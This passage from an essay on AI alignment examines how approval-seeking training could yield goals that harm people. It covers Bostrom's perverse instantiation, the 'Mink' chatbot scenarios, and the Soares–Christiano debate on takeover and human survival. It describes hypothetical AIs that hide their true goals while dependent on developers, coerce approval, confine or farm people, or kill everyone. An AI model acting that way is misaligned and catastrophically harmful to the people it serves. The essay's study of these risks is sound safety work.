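In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky came closer to a general argument. Suppose a system is trained on three human smiles, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as counterexamples, and later has to classify a molecular smiley face. The examples fit both a rule that classifies this as a smile and one that doesn't. People reject the smiley face at once because they know what they want the machine to do, but the examples don't contain that knowledge.

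He thinks new technology will keep producing cases like this. Pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks wouldn't teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone who breathes but has lost much of her brain, because they never had to decide this. For a system that wants human approval, the hard cases would include a computer simulation of a person, or a person whose brain it has rebuilt to be grateful. People disagree about those cases too, so even good training data might not settle them.

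Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard's revised plan that the machine would mass-produce things that resemble its programmers saying yes, and have them agree that hydrogen atoms are happy. This isn't quite fair, because the people the machine started with would have to accept the first of these things as human. But if the machine could persuade them to accept one, it could use that one's vote to help admit the next.

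### Wishes granted to the letter

A perfect concept of a smile wouldn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky imagines a system that counts as smiles exactly the expressions Hibbard would, on real human faces. While the system was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. With advanced technology, it would fix a face into a permanent smile and start making copies of that face.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its designers never intended. If the goal is to make us smile, the system paralyses our facial muscles into a grin. If the designers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make us happy, it puts electrodes in our brains' pleasure centres. Bostrom says the system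 may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what its designers meant.

These examples work best for goals that someone writes down and a machine follows strictly, but nobody writes down a language model's goal. If training on approval gives the model a goal, that goal will be built from concepts it learned from text, where a paralysed grin doesn't count as happiness. The goal might therefore be much closer to real approval than those of Bostrom's machines. How close it would have to be to avoid such outcomes depends on how many other ways of satisfying it the system can find.

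### A chatbot that wants delighted users

In chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company that trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users engaged. They tell four stories about Mink as a superintelligence, each with a more complicated link between its training and its goal than the last.

In the version with no complications, Mink wants what its training rewarded, so it puts people in cages and makes them chat all day and say how delightful the conversation is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this version unrealistically simple.

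In the scenario with one minor complication, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has designed to be endlessly delighted.

In a version of the scenario with one modest complication, whatever part of Mink detects an engaged user responds even more strongly to certain odd inputs, much as opioids affect the brain's reward system more than ordinary pleasures do. Mink's artificial partners then send it strangely capitalised nonsense forever.

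In the version with one big complication, Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain where this preference comes from. They compare it to the peacock's tail, which nobody would have predicted just from knowing that evolution rewards reproduction. They expect a real system to have many complications of different sizes. They also expect that Mink would claim to want good conversations for as long as it depended on the company that made it.

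The minor complication is the easiest to believe, because developers already train assistants with artificial partners, such as reward models and the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Nothing in those experiments could have taught an assistant that only real people matter. The modest complication is similar to a reward model giving nonsense a high score.

The taste for angry partners is harder to believe. If angry users tend to leave, any such taste that affected Mink's behaviour in training would have lowered its score, and the updates would have weakened the taste. It could survive if people who are arguing keep typing, or if it appeared only once Mink could choose its partners. The peacock comparison is a good reason to distrust any detailed forecast, including one that Mink will want something sensible. But we can't use it to estimate how often a surprising taste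 would be terrible.

All four versions also assume that Mink pursues one wish without limit and that there is nothing it refuses to do. A system with firm objections to confining people, of the kind Carlsmith hopes for, wouldn't behave like this even if it very much wanted its users to be delighted.

### Whether people are the cheapest means

People survive only in the first version of the story, because only that Mink needs them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could achieve almost any goal more efficiently without people. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or into a factory that makes wheels faster.

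The argument needs checking against goals about people, since symmetry isn't one. The table shows this check for the links in the chain from a good reply to a recorded score, and for predictable text.

| What the goal is attached to | What a powerful system might produce | Are people the cheapest means? |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the help | Solved problems, possibly easy ones it has created in order to solve them | Only if the help has to be for someone real |
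| A person's state of mind | Drugged or rewired people, or artificial minds that are always content | Perhaps, if only a human brain counts, though the brain doesn't need a normal life |
| Expressed approval | Endless button presses and words of praise | No, unless the praise has to come from people |
| The recorded score | A full log and a guard to protect it | No |
| Predictable text | A source that repeats itself | No, because people are an expensive and unreliable source |

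The predictable humans in Yudkowsky's 2023 guess belong in the last row. A program that prints the same letter forever is more predictable than any human, so these humans would exist only if the system's goal also required something that resembled a person.

Some invented figures illustrate the differences in energy use. Suppose a system's goal is to get as many approvals as possible, and energy limits how many it can get.

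| Source | Power used | Approvals a day | Approvals a day per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person living freely | 10,000 watts | 50 | 0.005 |
| A confined person | 500 watts | 5,000 | 10 |
| A stand-in running on a computer | 10 watts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The free person's 10,000 watts cover a home, travel and a share of everything else society makes. The confined person gets food, warmth and air, and presses the button about once every 12 seconds for 16 hours a day. Per watt, confinement produces 2,000 times as much approval as freedom, and stand-ins produce 10,000 times as much as confinement. The order would stay the same even if either ratio were a thousand times too high.

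The figures depend on the system wanting as many approvals as it can get. If it wanted every living person to be pleased with it once a day, more watts wouldn't help much after the first day's work, and the simplest plan might be to do something nice for everybody. Training on scores gives a system no obvious reason to stop at a fixed number of approvals, but no proof rules that out.

### When a system would farm people

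The system would keep people in confinement only if its goal required approval from humans in particular, did not count stand-ins as human, and could be met whether or not the people agreed to any of this.

The last two conditions can be matters of degree. A system might give some weight to a stand-in's approval, but less than to a person's. With the figures above, it would choose stand-ins over confined people if a stand-in's approval counts for more than a ten-thousandth of a confined person's. It would confine people rather than leave them free if a forced approval counts for more than one two-thousandth of a free one. So the system farms people if it almost completely disregards stand-ins but gives forced approval even a small fraction of the weight of free approval. It leaves people free only if it nearly disregards both. In that case a stand-in's approval has to count for less than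 a twenty-millionth of a free person's, because free people produce so few approvals per watt.

A goal learned from human text might not combine strictness about who approves with carelessness about why. People who write about approval generally don't count coerced praise, so a system that had learned the ordinary concept would care about both. But people don't always apply the concept consistently. For example, dictators have enjoyed forced applause from people, though they would probably have enjoyed applause from a machine less.

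Chicken farming shows that real producers can have the combination for a different reason. Hardly any egg producer has a final goal about hens. They keep hens because nobody has yet found a cheaper way to make eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that factory farms put hens in terrible conditions because executives mainly cared about the number of eggs. Breeding has also left some modern chickens with breasts so heavy that they can't walk. If an AI needed humans but had no attachment to the ones alive now, it could likewise clone or breed people who produced more of what it wanted.

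Farming people might therefore be a temporary stage. An AI that could control people but couldn't yet build convincing stand-ins would have a reason to keep people, even if it would later prefer the stand-ins. If its goal were about text or button presses, that stage would probably be short or never happen, since language models can already imitate a delighted user easily. The stage would last much longer if the goal required a living brain, which nobody knows how to build.

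### Whether a little concern is enough

People might be safe from all this if the system also cared about them a little. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) describes what he expects from an AI that doesn't care about people at all. After he published it, he and Paul Christiano argued about how much a little care would protect people.

Soares argues that such an AI would burn living matter for energy. If it left the Earth alone and collected the Sun's light instead, the planet would freeze. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another that could compete with it, so the AI would be safer if it got rid of them. He says people haven't replaced cows because they can't yet turn the same atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like them.

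Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. (The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, which is near the top of that range.) Keeping the planet habitable might also slow the AI's expansion by roughly a month. Sparing people would sacrifice so little that even a tiny preference for their survival or their death would decide whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

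He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought AIs at war with each other might strip the Earth to gain a few days' advantage, that a weak AI might be unable to win without mass killing, and that an AI might want to use the Earth for something else. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20% and gave a 40% chance that it would kill more than half.

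Soares replied that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But if it replaced humanity with an improved version, he would still count that as killing everyone. He compared this to what people might do with nature if they had the power. Even those who love the environment might remove its cruellest parasites, and after enough such changes, it would no longer be the environment they set out to protect.

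The two continued the argument later that year. Christiano said that people who try to help weaker creatures usually notice when the creatures hate the help, and then try something else. He thought an AI would need only a very small amount of that ordinary kindness to avoid murdering us. Soares answered that people's wishes aren't very consistent, so they might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. The discussion moved Soares slightly towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

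Christiano's calculation works because the AI gives up almost nothing by leaving people alone. That is true if its goal is to get helium. It is also true if its goal is approval and stand-ins for people count, since it can build the stand-ins on other planets. But it isn't true if the approval must come from real people. With the invented figures, letting them live freely would mean giving up 99.95% of the approvals the AI could get by using the same energy on confined people.

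Christiano estimates that saving everyone would take a billionth of an AI's resources, so such an AI could easily do it by devoting a millionth to people's freedom. But if people are the resource, a millionth would free only about 8,000 out of eight billion. A little concern therefore gives the least protection against the systems that need people most. Similarly, people who care somewhat about chickens still eat a great many of them.

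### Care of the wrong kind

More concern would help only if it were concern for the right thing. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they suppose that an AI gives a small share of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They list several ways to carry that out:

- It grants every wish, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
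- It separates people so that they can't hurt each other, and most of them ruin their own lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It holds everyone to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It decides that every animal counts as a person and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous ones.

They present these as illustrations, not predictions, and mostly expect that an AI wouldn't care about people's freedom. On another page, *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, they suggest that an AI that loved its creators in a slightly wrong way might preserve them as if in amber, keep them alive against their will, or stop them having children.

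In Yudkowsky and Soares's list, the AI seems to settle on one odd interpretation without ever asking anyone about it. A system that understood people well would know that they would object to most of these outcomes, and if it cared about those objections, it would avoid nearly everything on the list. Christiano's point about noticing when help is unwelcome applies here. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something like this could work in principle. They say engineers might one day build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to achieve, without anyone having to list every human value, but they doubt that present training methods can do it.

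A wish for approval differs from that aim, even though people tend to withhold approval from things they object to. A system that cares about what people want would treat an objection as a reason to stop, but one that wants their approval could remove the objection with persuasion, drugs or surgery as well as with good behaviour. It could therefore pay close attention to every complaint and still be very bad for the people who made them.

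An AI with such a goal could be worse for people than an indifferent one. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it has no reason to keep anyone alive in misery. An AI that needs living people has a reason to keep them alive for as long as they produce what it wants, even if they would rather die.

### Near misses and suffering

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call the worst of these outcomes suffering risks, or *s-risks*, which they define as outcomes that cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They argue that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in both severity and probability, that people with very different values have a common interest in preventing them, and that a superintelligence could prevent them as well as cause them.

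Brian Tomasik connects this to attempts at alignment that nearly succeed. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he argues that a system with almost the right values could produce astronomical amounts of suffering, so promoting one's own values more effectively can sometimes make the future worse by those same values. He describes a "Laffer-type curve" for alignment research, after the curve in economics on which a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between.

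A toy model shows how that could happen. Let *a* be the chance that a system's goal involves people at all. If it does, let *a* also be the chance that the system treats them well. Then

P(no people) = 1 − a, P(people suffer) = a(1 − a), P(people do well) = a²

The last two columns give the average value of the future, counting "no people" as 0 and "people do well" as 1. Suffering counts as −1 in the first of these columns and −10 in the second.

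| a | No people | People suffer | People do well | Value, suffering at −1 | Value, suffering at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.89 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | −2.25 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Better alignment raises the chance of suffering until *a* reaches 0.5 and lowers it after that. Someone who thinks suffering is ten times as bad as a good future is good would prefer a universe without people until *a* is above about 0.91, while someone who weighs the two equally would accept the gamble once *a* reaches 0.5. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether a half-successful attempt at alignment is worthwhile.

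The model's weakest assumption is that one number controls both chances. Training on human text and approval might raise the first chance without changing the second. Research aimed directly at how a system treats people could raise the second alone, which would lower the risk of suffering at every point on the curve. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends such targeted work, including research into AI designs that make near misses less likely, partly because broader efforts influence many things at once and could backfire.

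Yudkowsky and Soares think close misses are implausible, including the case of a machine that lacks only a liking for novelty. They point out that engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost certainly be able to stop the system before it acted on its flawed values. This is a good answer to the idea that developers will get 99% of human values into a machine and miss the rest. But it doesn't apply to a wish for approval, which developers don't need such skill to produce. If that wish forms at all, it forms by accident, because training happened to reward winning approval.

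A different objection is that most near misses wouldn't involve much suffering. People work to bring about good futures, and hardly anyone works to bring about the worst ones, so a terrible outcome would have to happen by chance and in a particular way. The goals in the first table partly support this. A system whose goal was for people to *feel* pleased would have a reason to prevent suffering, even if it did so by keeping them drugged and contented. A system whose goal was a full log or predictable text wouldn't need minds at all. The danger is greatest when the goal is expressed approval, because a person can press a button or smile while feeling wretched. A system that counted only button presses would have no reason to prevent misery for its own sake, though it might have a practical reason if miserable people pressed less often.

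The scale of the suffering would depend mostly on whether the stand-ins could suffer. In the energy comparison, the power that supports one free person runs a thousand stand-ins, and a system that had spread to other stars could run vastly more. If they could suffer, they would account for nearly all the suffering there was. A galaxy full of stand-ins that felt nothing would still be a waste, though it would contain no suffering. A system trying to save energy would leave out whatever didn't help to produce approval, which might include the capacity to feel. But anything able to give convincing approval might have feelings of some kind, and there is no accepted way to find out.
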